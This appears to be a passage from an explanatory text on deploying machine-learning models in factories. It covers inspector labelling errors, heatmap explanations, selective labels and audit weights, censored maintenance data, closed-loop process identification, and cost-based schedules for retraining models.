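Rožanec and colleagues assumed in their experiment that human labellers make no mistakes, but real inspectors make many. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry check 140 parts. The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the 80% that See gives as the industry average, but also 35% of the good ones.

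Fatigue can make operators' judgments less reliable. Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023), in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning for Visual Inspection*, report that people's labelling accuracy fell over time in their experiments, which they attribute to fatigue. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022) warns that tired inspectors are more likely to miss a defect when almost every part is good. *When automated processes actually slow down production*, a blog post from Siemens, which sells a remedy, puts the share of false alarms in automated circuit-board inspection at up to 95% and attributes reviewers' mistakes to the resulting alarm fatigue.

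Suppose the reviewers on the camera line are wrong 10% of the time. Of the 80 defective parts among the day's 150 reviews, they pass 8, and of the 70 good parts, they reject 7. That adds 15 wrong labels to the data set every day. If the mistakes are random, a model trained on thousands of labels can partly average them out. But if all the reviewers mistake the same harmless shadow for a scratch, the model will learn to make the same mistake.

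The same error rate distorts an audit sample far more. Among 1,000 unflagged parts, about two are defective. Reviewers who wrongly reject 10% of good parts would label around 100 good parts as defective, so nearly all the "missed defects" in the audit would be good parts. The plant has to recheck every rejected part before using an audit to estimate recall.

Reviewers' mistakes also change the cost rule. If reviewers catch only 90% of defects and scrap 10% of the good parts they check, worth 20 euros each, the break-even probability of a defect rises from 1% to about 2.2%.

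Plants rarely know their reviewers' true error rate, but they can measure disagreement by giving the same parts to two people. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of parts. Raw agreement flatters them, however, because two people who guessed would also agree quite often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

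On the 150 flagged parts, the two reviewers agree 82% of the time and would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.64. On a random sample with 1% defects, they would still agree on 82% of parts, but chance agreement would be about 81%, so kappa would be only 0.07 even though the reviewers are no worse. Kappa values can be compared only between samples with a similar share of defects, and a sample with very few defects provides little evidence of whether people can recognise one.

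### Getting more reliable labels

One remedy is to have more than one person label each part. If three reviewers each make errors 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, which cuts the day's 15 wrong labels to about 4. The third person only has to look at the 27 or so parts on which the first two disagree, so this takes about 327 reviews instead of 450, still more than double the 150 needed with one reviewer. For the Philips images, a more careful procedure that sorts cases first could raise the labelling effort from eight hours to 24.

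Voting helps only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, so they should not see each other's answers. Inspectors can be confident and wrong, so repeating only the inspections about which the first inspector felt unsure can miss errors. A study by See tested a multi-stage inspection based on inspectors' confidence ratings and found that it was not an effective way to improve accuracy.

Reviewers who share a misunderstanding, or have never agreed where "acceptable" ends, need a defect catalogue rather than more votes. It should show photographs of borderline parts, with the verdict on each and the reason for it, such as "scratch under 2 mm, accept". The business expert should approve the catalogue, because its verdicts decide what the customer gets. Each version needs a date so that a data expert can find labels made under an older standard. The reviewed cases in the tool described in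 *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* could serve a similar purpose if trainees compared their decisions with those of experts, although the paper's benchmark did not cover this use.

To measure how reliably people find defects, the plant can mix in test parts whose true condition it already knows. Rožanec and colleagues suggest showing inspectors synthetic images with known labels to check their attention. Images are safer than real defective parts, which somebody has to remove from the line afterwards. Results come slowly, because an inspector who gets five test defects a day needs 20 working days to see 100. If the inspector finds 90 of them, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, which is precise enough to notice a serious problem but not to rank inspectors against one another.

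### Whether explanations help

Rožanec and colleagues want to combine active learning with explanations. In their scheme, the line accepts or rejects a part automatically if the model's confidence is high enough, and sends it to an inspector otherwise. The inspector also gets an *anomaly map*, which colours the areas of the image where the model detected a possible defect.

The best factory evidence on such maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment from the summer of 2021 with 56 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, nearly everyone available on one shift. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and the model's quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that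 a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong. A randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. The researchers excluded six workers who ran out of time and two who obviously misbehaved, for example by approving everything. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years' experience.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
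| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct verdicts of the model that workers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong verdicts of the model that workers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Average time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that people rejected and the share of good boards that they approved. The heatmap raised it by 7.7 percentage points without slowing people down.

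Experienced workers who saw only the score did clearly worse than the model alone. Experienced workers with the heatmap did slightly better than the model overall, but found no more defects.

The model's results imply that it got only five of the 200 images wrong, with two missed defects and three false alarms. Each worker therefore saw 195 correct verdicts. Workers who saw only the score overruled about 13 of these, compared with about 3 in the heatmap group. Most of the heatmaps' benefit came from workers overruling fewer correct verdicts. The finding that heatmaps also help people catch the model's mistakes is statistically significant, but it is based on only the five images the model got wrong.

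Senoner and colleagues argue that a heatmap lets experts compare the model's reasons with their own knowledge. This is doubtful, because when they repeated the experiment with untrained online workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and defect detection by 11.3 points, nearly the same as for the Siemens staff. Perhaps the heatmap mainly shows people where to look, and a plain box around the suspicious area would work as well.

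Senoner and colleagues also tested 113 American radiologists on 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the groups with and without heatmaps both recognised 90.4% of the images with lung lesions. An earlier experiment on hospital diagnoses, which they cite, found a gain of only 1.5 points. They suspect that trust was lower in that experiment because participants were also shown a deliberately biased model.

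At Siemens, 14% of the boards were defective, a much higher rate than on a normal production line, and the task lasted about half an hour. Heatmaps might help less after six months of daily use, once workers are used to them.

### Accepting the machine's verdict

Workers can also trust the model too much. The radiologists who saw heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the model's wrong verdicts, while those who saw only the score overruled 57.7%. The heatmaps made them more willing to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The heatmaps still helped overall, because most of the model's answers were right. Rožanec and colleagues, summarising research on people working with machines, note that people tend to shift responsibility for decisions onto the machine and may then miss cases that need their own judgment.

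This makes the model look better than it is. Suppose reviewers on the camera line go along with the model on 14 of the 70 good parts it flags. The records then list 94 of the 150 flagged parts as defective, so the model's precision appears to be 63% when it is 53%. A data expert who looked only at those labels might conclude that the model had improved.

To measure how much inspectors rely on the model, the plant can include test parts on which the model is known to be wrong and count how many of those predictions inspectors overrule. It can also hide the prediction for a random sample of parts until the inspector has recorded a judgment. These labels are independent of the model, so they are more useful to the data expert than labels from inspectors who have already seen its prediction.

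A recent pilot at Silverline, a kitchen-appliance manufacturer in Turkey, illustrates how hard it is to judge this from the outside. Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, describe a robot arm that moves a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of cooker hoods. The model marks suspected defects on a screen and sounds an alert, and the operator decides whether to accept the hood. Checking a hood took 61 seconds instead of 82, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82% less often. (The paper's results give this as the number of looks, but its abstract calls it viewing time.)

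Ünal and colleagues interpret this as less visual work, which was the system's purpose. The camera does the tedious scanning, so the operator has less reason to look. Operators also reported significantly lower mental demand. In interviews, they were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI, which suggests they did not trust it blindly.

Several operators said they felt less directly engaged, which may mean that they have largely stopped checking for themselves. The model was about 85% accurate, and Ünal and colleagues considered this good enough for the pilot because an operator verifies every region that it flags. That check catches false alarms, which were most of the model's errors (it flagged lit button icons on white hoods as defects), but a scratch that the model misses will be caught only if an operator looks at the unflagged surface.

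Both readings are probably partly true, since the system saves effort by giving people less to inspect. Whether this lets more defects through depends on how many the model misses and how many of those the operators used to catch. Ünal and colleagues report neither number. Silverline could find out by sending hoods with known defects down the line and comparing how many the operator finds with and without the camera system.

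## How a model's own decisions distort its training data

When both the camera and the operator miss a scratch, the customer gets a scratched hood and the plant's records list that hood as good. If a data expert later retrains the model on those records, the training data will include one more example of a scratch labelled "good".

This is a case of *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines the term as a situation in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label, so the labelled cases are not a random subset. Medicine has long had the same problem, called verification bias, because doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. In a factory, the earlier decision is often the model's own, which creates a feedback loop of the kind the EU's AI Act addresses.

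### Missed defects in the records

On the 10,000-part line, inspectors label only the 150 flagged parts (80 defective, 70 good), and 20 defects go unnoticed among the other 9,850. The two obvious ways for a data expert to retrain on these records both go wrong.

A new model trained only on the reviewed parts would badly overestimate the risk for ordinary parts, because 53% of the reviewed parts are defective, compared with 1% of all parts. The odds of a defect among the reviewed parts are 80 to 70, more than a hundred times the true odds of 1 to 99.

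The other is to count every unflagged part as good. The records then contain 80 defective parts and 9,920 good ones. Only 0.2% of the "good" labels are wrong, but those 20 parts are a fifth of all the defective ones, and they have the kinds of defect the model already detects poorly.

Suppose 25 of the day's 100 defects are hairline cracks, of which the model flags 10 and misses 15. The records say that 60% of cracked parts are good. A retrained model that cannot tell the flagged cracks from the others will give each one a 40% chance of being a defect. If the line flags parts at 50%, it now flags none of the cracks, and the number of missed defects rises from 20 to 30 a day. In the next batch of records, all 25 cracked parts count as good. (A more flexible model might separate the two groups of cracks perfectly, but then it would only reproduce the old model's mistakes.)

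The decline also doesn't show up in the records. They list no missed defects before or after retraining, so recall appears to be 100% both times, while true recall falls from 80% to 70%.

### Audit samples and their weights

The remedy is an audit sample. If inspectors check 500 randomly chosen unflagged parts, they find about one defect on average (500 × 20 / 9,850). Each unflagged part had a 500 / 9,850 chance of being audited, so each audited part stands for 19.7 unflagged parts (9,850 / 500). This number is its *inverse-probability weight*. Inspectors review every flagged part, so those parts have a weight of 1.

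| | Labelled parts | Weight | Parts they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defective | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Flagged, good | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| Audited, defective | 1 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Audited, good | 499 | 19.7 | 9,830.3 |
| Total | 650 | | 10,000 |

Estimated recall is now 80 / 99.7, or 80%, which is correct. For retraining, the software multiplies the model's error on each part by that part's weight. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes the same correction for decisions about people, such as a university that learns grades only for the students it admits. The correction works only if every case has some chance of getting a label. Without an audit, unflagged parts are never labeled, so weighting can't correct for their absence.

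To calculate the weights, the data expert also has to know each unflagged part's chance of being checked. That chance is unknown if inspectors choose parts because something looks odd to them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that analysts can adjust for the reasons behind a selection only if the data include those reasons. A random number generator should therefore pick the parts.

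De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. They propose filling in some of the missing labels in cases where experts decide consistently. That would not help on this line, where no expert has looked at the unflagged parts.

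At 2 euros a review, the audit costs 1,000 euros a day, more than three times as much as reviewing the flagged parts, and the one defect it catches saves 200 euros. The business expert has to approve spending the remaining 800 euros on information, and the shift supervisor has to find the inspectors.

A single day's audit is also nearly useless for estimating recall. It finds no defects on about one day in three, which gives an estimate of 100%, and two or more on about one day in four, which gives 67% or lower. Pooling 20 working days narrows the likely range to roughly 74% to 87%. In retraining, one wrongly rejected part in the audit would count as about 20 defects, which is one more reason to recheck rejected parts.

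A plant can find more missed defects with the same 500 reviews by auditing a larger share of the most suspicious parts. Suppose the 850 unflagged parts with the highest scores include 15 missed defects, and the other 9,000 include five. Checking 250 random parts from each group finds four or five defects a day instead of one. Each checked part then has a weight of 3.4 in the first group and 36 in the second, and the estimate of missed defects is about as precise as a plain audit of 850 parts would give.

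*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) describes a similar arrangement at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. A model flags microscope images of silicon sensors that seem to show scratches or dust, and an inspector checks them. The inspector also gets 10% of the images that the model classified as normal, because people who saw only suspicious images would tend to approve them all.

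To measure the model's accuracy, people labelled all 5,030 images from 15 sensors. The model had missed 2.5% of the images with a scratch, stain or speck of dust, 12 in total. Checking only 10% of the images would have found about one of the 12. Labelling every image was practical because inspectors need about two seconds for each, or less than three hours in total.

Grönroos and colleagues then retrained the part of the model that detects anomalies, using about twice as many examples of them. Recall on a separate test set rose from 94.9% to 96.3%, so the model missed five images instead of seven. They did not compare this with retraining on unaudited records, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the missing labels would have done.

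There is little evidence from factories. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists fields in which researchers have studied selective labels, including healthcare, hiring, policing, lending and wildlife conservation. The list does not include manufacturing, although it is not presented as complete. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) discusses 22 examples of what can go wrong with AI in industry, and none involves a model distorting its own training data.

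One of their examples comes close. A train manufacturer wanted to predict engine wear from metal particles in the oil, which should increase as an engine wears. In one train, the particles sometimes decreased. A member of the data team followed the train and found that the engine leaked and people kept topping up the oil.

### Failures that maintenance prevents

Predictive maintenance removes the evidence more thoroughly, because acting on a correct warning prevents the failure that would have confirmed it. Suppose a model warns that 50 bearings will fail within seven days, and 40 of them would if left in place. The crew replaces all 50, and nothing fails. If a warning counts as correct only when a fault follows, the records now contain 50 false alarms, and a model retrained on them learns that hot, vibrating bearings are safe. Deleting the 50 cases is no better, because the only failures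 left are those the old model missed.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name *performative prediction* to the general problem that people act on a prediction and thereby change the outcome. They proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data depend only weakly on the model. That stable model is not necessarily the best one, and when a crew replaces every suspect bearing, the data depend strongly on the model.

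A more accurate record for a replaced bearing would be "still working after six months". Statisticians call such a lifetime *censored*: the bearing lasted at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer it would have lasted. *Survival models* can use this partial information. The simplest is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies the shares of parts that survive each moment of failure:

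S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here d is the number of parts that fail at a given moment and n is the number in use just before it. Say a plant installs ten bearings. Two fail in month 4, the crew replaces four working ones in month 6, and two of the remaining four fail in month 8. The estimated share that lasts beyond month 8 is 8/10 × 2/4, or 40%. Other ways of treating the four replaced bearings give quite different answers:

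| Treatment of the replaced bearings | Share lasting beyond month 8 |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20% |
| Leave them out | 33% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 40% |
| Assume they would have lasted | 60% |

*Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (Ganesaraman and Kulkarni, 2026) examines this problem in plants that replace each machine when it fails and all machines together at fixed intervals. Counting only observed failures makes lifetimes look too short, which leads plants to replace machines too often. In the paper's numerical experiments, schedules based on Kaplan–Meier estimates eventually cost almost no more than replacing machines at the best possible interval.

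That works because the crew replaces working parts on a calendar schedule. If the crew replaces them when a model warns of failure, the replaced parts are the ones closest to failing. If all four replaced bearings had been days from breaking, the true share lasting beyond month 8 would be 20%, half the Kaplan–Meier estimate. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) calls it unreasonable to assume that replacement and failure times are independent, since the crew probably knows something about a machine's condition. According to *Deep Copula-Based Survival Analysis for Dependent Censoring with Identifiability Guarantees* (2023), observational data alone cannot show whether they are independent.

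More elaborate survival models adjust for what the crew knew. They don't directly reduce production, but the maintenance manager has to make technicians record the date, the reason and the sensor readings for every replacement. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) tests such an approach on data from more than 4,000 real service contracts, supplemented with simulated data. According to the paper, the estimates may be biased if the records leave out anything relevant to past maintenance decisions.

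The adjustment also requires that some parts stay in service after the model warns about them. *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) states that in medical trials, every subject must have some chance of remaining under observation until the event. If a crew acts on every warning, no part that the model warns about stays in service until it fails. On a cheap pump with a standby, the plant could ignore a few randomly chosen warnings and wait to see whether the pump fails. The business expert would have to accept the breakdowns, and whoever is responsible for safety would have to confirm that a failure can't hurt anyone.

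The bearing study *RULSurv* (2024) shows how easily research can miss this difficulty. Its test-rig data included every bearing's failure time, so the researchers artificially cut off 25%, 50% or 75% of the lifetimes. They did so at random, unlike a crew acting on warnings.

Teardown inspection provides evidence without a breakdown. The workshop opens a replaced bearing and records whether it was cracked, worn or sound. If 40 of the 50 bearings are badly damaged, the data expert can label those warnings as correct. A teardown can't supply a failure date, and technicians may disagree about how much wear counts as "about to fail". A teardown also takes workshop hours and can destroy a part that the plant could have refurbished, so the maintenance manager must agree, and perhaps the supplier if the part is under warranty. The workshop can open a random sample and weight the results as in the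 inspection audit.

### Controllers that remove the variation

Process control loses information even when instruments record everything. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality Over Quantity*, give the example of a distillation column, where more reflux (condensed liquid sent back into the column) makes the product purer. When purity drops, the controller or an operator increases the reflux. High reflux therefore coincides with low purity in the plant's data, and a naive model would learn that reflux lowers purity.

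A simplified calculation shows why. Let y be the deviation of purity from its target and u the deviation of reflux from its usual rate. Suppose that, ignoring delays,

y = 2u + d

where d is a disturbance, such as a change in the feed. The controller sets u = −5y. Solving the two equations gives y = d/11 and u = −5d/11, so the controller removes ten elevenths of the disturbance, and every data point lies on the line y = −0.2u. A model fitted to these points puts the effect of reflux at −0.2 when it is really +2. The −0.2 is simply the controller's own rule turned around, and it would be the same if the true effect were 3 or 10.

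The remedy is to add small planned changes, r, to the controller's output, so that u = −5y + r. On average, purity then changes by 2r/11 and reflux by r/11. Dividing the change in purity by the change in reflux gives the true effect, 2.

*The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) describes an Australian sugar mill in the mid-1990s where the old controllers reacted too slowly when the variety of cane changed. To get usable data despite these disturbances, engineers added random variations of 30% of full scale to the mill's speed and 20% to the flap that feeds it.

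The first controller the engineers designed from the results performed poorly. The old controllers had been running during the experiment, and the resulting model was accurate only for slow changes like those the old controllers made. The engineers repeated the experiment with a faster controller in place, and the mill accepted the controller they designed from the new data. Bitmead expected the experiments to reduce juice extraction somewhat, but no one measured by how much.

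Smaller changes disturb production less, but halving their size means running the test about four times as long for the same precision. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) develops test signals that keep output disturbance within set limits, which would let a business expert decide in advance how far quality may deviate. Operators also have to agree, since one who doesn't know about a test might mistake the change for a fault and correct it. Siang and colleagues recommend deciding with plant staff which changes to make and on which control loops.

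Old data can sometimes make a new plant test unnecessary. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) combines several archived records from gas turbines, none of which was informative enough alone. It selects informative stretches instead of using one very long record, where uninformative data would overwhelm them.

Engineers at the sugar mill had always assumed that closing the flap would lower the mill's torque, and the old control system relied on this assumption. But the fitted models repeatedly showed almost no effect. To check, the engineers switched off the automatic control for about eight minutes and moved the flap. The torque hardly changed, while the cane in the feed chute rose almost to its upper limit. Some people at the mill still needed persuading after the test.

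## Deciding when an update is worth its cost

Audits, teardowns and plant tests give a data expert better data for updating a model, but the update costs money too. In *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015) give the example of a chemical plant whose sensors report every second. A model that learned from every reading would update itself about 30 million times a year, but the changes that require an update, such as a new supplier, happen perhaps once a year. They argue that a plant should treat each update as an investment and make it only if the expected return is high enough.

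Estimating the return on an update takes both a data expert and a business expert. On the camera line, the data expert might find that the model misses one more defect a day for every five days since its last update. The business expert knows that a missed defect costs 200 euros. Together they can work out that each day without an update adds 40 euros to the daily loss.

They also have to agree on what an update costs. If it takes 2,000 new labels at 2 euros each, 3,000 euros of the data expert's time and 1,000 euros of testing, the total is 8,000 euros. Žliobaitė and colleagues set the cost of labels to zero in their study, although they write that laboratory values are often the main bottleneck in a chemical plant. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) also counts validation, governance and disruption to users. For example, operators who have learned which of the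 old model's alarms to ignore have to learn this again for the new model.

### The simplest schedule

Let K be the cost of an update and c the amount by which the daily loss grows each day. Suppose every update brings this loss back to zero. After t days the daily loss is ct, so over an interval of T days it adds up to cT²/2, or cT/2 per day. The update itself costs K/T per day. The average daily cost is therefore

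K/T + cT/2

It is lowest where its slope, −K/T² + c/2, is zero, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2K/c)

With K = 8,000 euros and c = 40 euros, that is 20 days.

| Interval | Updates, euros a day | Ageing model, euros a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 20 days | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 40 days | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 90 days | 89 | 1,800 | 1,889 |

Halving or doubling the best interval adds only 25% to the cost, so rough estimates are good enough. If the data expert puts c at half or twice its true value, the plant pays about 6% more than it has to. But a 90-day schedule, which a plant might choose because managers meet every quarter, costs more than twice as much as the best one. Maintenance engineers make the same kind of trade-off for machines. NTNU's *Standard model for maintenance interval optimization* divides the cost of preventive work by the interval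 and adds the expected cost of failures, which depends on the interval.

To estimate c, the data expert can keep the previous version running in the background, as Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest. Inspectors already check every part that the new version flags, so the extra work is limited to parts that only the old version flags. If the old version is 20 days older and catches four fewer defects a day, the loss has grown by 800 euros in 20 days, or 40 euros a day.

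At the best update interval, the ageing model has lost the plant exactly 8,000 euros since the last update, which is also the cost of an update. As a rule of thumb, the plant can therefore update the model when the accumulated loss reaches the cost of an update, without needing a forecast. If the loss suddenly jumps once and stays high, the plant will pay at most twice what it would have paid with perfect foresight.

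### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the model's performance declines steadily. Suppose steel from a new supplier suddenly raises the loss by 1,000 euros a day. On a 20-day schedule, the plant would wait ten days on average for the next update and lose another 10,000 euros, more than an extra update costs.

Revalidation can make K much larger. If a customer requires tests costing 24,000 euros before accepting a changed model, K rises to 32,000 euros, the best interval doubles to 40 days and the lowest possible cost doubles to 1,600 euros a day. Validation time also matters. If validation takes 25 days and the plant can prepare only one update at a time, the plant will miss every second date on a 20-day schedule.

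An update can also make the model worse. If one update in ten causes 10,000 euros of damage before anyone notices, that adds 1,000 euros to the expected cost of each update and lengthens the best interval between updates to about 21 days. The risk is greatest when the apparent drift is really a data fault.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more cautious policy on 13 data streams. The policy retrains the model only if a detector has found drift, enough labels have arrived and measured accuracy has fallen. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions are not met, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. It can also go back to the old model if the new one does badly in a trial.

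They had expected this policy to do at least as well as simpler ones everywhere, but it didn't. When retraining cost little, policies that retrained frequently did better. At higher retraining costs, the cautious policy beat all three alternatives (periodic retraining, detector-triggered retraining and no retraining) on four of the 13 streams, each within a limited range of costs. On the stream with deliberately corrupted data, which was supposed to show its strength, it lost to the policies that simply retrained. When retraining cost no more than a single wrong prediction, leaving out the trial improved the result on 11 streams. Retraining usually costs factories far more than that (on the camera line, an update costs as much as 40 missed defects), but the experiment does show that precautions can make results worse.

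### A schedule, a drift alarm or a measured loss

A plant can update a model on fixed dates, when a drift detector raises an alarm, or when the measured loss passes a limit. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs. In the main experiment, drift began halfway through each stream of 10,000 cases, and each policy could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times. The drift detector, ADWIN, monitored the model's errors. The table gives average accuracy after the drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

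| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error above a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule clearly outperformed both triggers, the error limit and ADWIN, under sudden and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, both triggers did slightly better than the schedule, but the error limit's lead was not statistically significant. The error limit failed mostly because it used up its retrainings on noise before the drift began. ADWIN often failed to detect gradual drift.

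Dasari takes this as a case for fixed schedules, but the experiment used a very tight error limit of 27% over the latest 200 cases, when the normal error rate was about 24%. Chance alone typically moves a 200-case average by about 3 percentage points, so false alarms were almost certain. A wider limit would have wasted fewer retrainings but reacted later. The cap on retrainings also made each false alarm more damaging than it would be in a plant that could run one more update.

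Bayram and colleagues got the opposite result with the vacuum pumps at Uddeholm, where labels arrived within 20 minutes. Dasari's simulations also assume immediate labels but use no factory data. Data from a wind farm and from pump sensors failed the suitability checks.

How quickly a plant can label parts probably determines which update policy it can use. On the camera line, auditing 500 unflagged parts a day for 20 days would find about 20 missed defects if the model had not aged and about 22 if it had aged as assumed. Chance alone moves that count by four or five. The plant therefore can't measure the loss from ageing quickly enough to trigger an update, so a schedule is the sensible default, with extra updates after known changes such as a new supplier. Dasari proposes testing combinations like this but has not done so.

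*When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) gives some further support for scheduled updates. It ranks update policies by a weighted sum of forecast error, computing time and instability. Updating at fixed intervals ranked best in most settings, but when computing time was weighted very heavily, it was best to adjust the model's parameters without changing its form.

### Putting a price on an alarm

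A drift test shows whether a change is bigger than chance would explain, which is a different matter from whether an update would pay. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, contrasts the two questions as "Is this surprising?" and "Is acting worth it?", and proposes retraining when

probability of a real change > cost of retraining / cost of not retraining after a real change

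In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model costs $500 a day. If the change is certain, retraining is worthwhile when the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. If it would stay stale for 20 days, the loss would be $10,000, so a 10% probability that the change is real is enough to justify retraining.

A data expert could use past alarms to estimate the probability that a new drift alarm is real. If three of the last ten alarms were real, the probability is about 30%, and it is higher if a buyer has just changed suppliers. The drift test's 5% significance level is not this probability. Katz recommends doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. He also suggests fitting a small "shadow" model to recent data. If it does much better than the deployed model, retraining will probably help. If both do badly, the problem may be in the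 sensors or the labels.

Katz, who works in finance at Airbnb, argues this but does not test it. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues tested a related method in *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025). It forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of possible future ones, then compares the likely total costs. The table shows their results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall, over eight periods. A cost of 1 means getting every prediction in one period wrong.

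| | Retrainings at a cost of 0.1 each | Total cost | Retrainings at a cost of 0.9 each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Forecasting method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both retraining costs, which was too rarely at the lower cost and too often at the higher one. At the higher cost, even never retraining cost less (2.78) than using ADWIN.

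Drift also matters only if it affects cases the model still has to predict. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that ordinary drift detection can trigger retraining even when the model's errors are on cases unlike the ones people are asking about. If a model has become unreliable only for a product variant that the plant no longer makes, the plant has no reason to update it.

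### Scheduling maintenance for advanced process control

Process engineers have worked on this problem for *advanced process control* (APC), software that steers a plant using a model of how it responds. *APC maintenance scheduling* (Mayo, Rhinehart and Madihally, *Hydrocarbon Processing*, 2020) combines the benefits of APC, such as higher throughput and less variation, into a value per day. This value falls as the process drifts from the model. Recalibration can restore it, but gains little if done too early, and waiting too long loses more than the work would have cost.

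*Advanced Process Control Optimum Maintenance* (2020) describes how to calculate the best interval from the form of the decline, which the plant models using its own performance criteria. The equations are dimensionless, so engineers can compare units of different sizes and in different industries. The simple formula above also has a dimensionless form. If x is the chosen interval divided by the best one, the cost relative to the minimum is (x + 1/x)/2, whatever K and c are. For a 90-day schedule, x is 4.5 and the cost is 2.36 times the minimum.

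According to *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (Control Global, 2020), by the same three engineers, performance typically declines very little at first and much more later on. Delay therefore costs more than the simple formula predicts. For example, if the loss grows with the square of time, doubling the best interval raises the cost by 67% instead of 25%.

Mayo's thesis at Oklahoma State University, *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, adds models of installation costs and of learning within the organisation. Recalibration gets cheaper as engineers gain practice. In the simple formula, if the recalibration cost K falls from 8,000 to 4,500 euros, the best interval shortens from 20 to 15 days and the average cost falls from 800 to 600 euros a day.

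When companies approve an APC project, they usually leave decline and recalibration out of the economic calculation, but the projects remain very attractive with both included. This finding rests on economic modelling, and Mayo notes that the installation-cost models need more testing. Even so, it gives companies one less reason to omit the maintenance budget. Control Global also reports that operations staff need to help plan the schedule, because their support and budget determine whether the work gets done on time.

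### When the business goal changes

A model can become unsuitable even though it predicts as well as ever. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* describes a plant that used to sell everything it could make, so engineers set up its controller to maximise throughput. Demand then fell, and the plant now runs at lower rates and wants to minimise operating costs. This causes problems with three parts of the controller:

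- **Tuning.** How strongly the controller reacts depends on which valves and other settings it can still move. Engineers tuned it for full production, where some of these were already at their limits.
- **Constraints.** The cheapest way to run the plant comes up against different limits from the fastest way. Engineers probably never commissioned the controller with this combination, so they may have to recommission or even redesign it.
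- **Models.** The plant may respond differently at lower rates, which makes the controller's predictions poor.

If the goal changes but the controller keeps pushing for throughput, its readings and prediction errors look the same as before, so no drift test raises an alarm. Once operators reduce production, an input test may well raise one, but it can't show that the goal has changed. Retraining on the old records wouldn't help much either, because they come from a plant at full production.

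The same can happen on the camera line if a new contract raises the cost of a missed defect from 200 to 2,000 euros. The model's accuracy doesn't change, but parts are now worth reviewing at a defect probability of 0.1% instead of 1%. The daily loss from ageing also grows ten times as fast, so the best update interval falls from 20 days to about six. The business expert has to tell the data expert about the contract. One safeguard is to write down the goal and prices behind each model and have the business expert confirm them at every scheduled update.

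### When to retire a model

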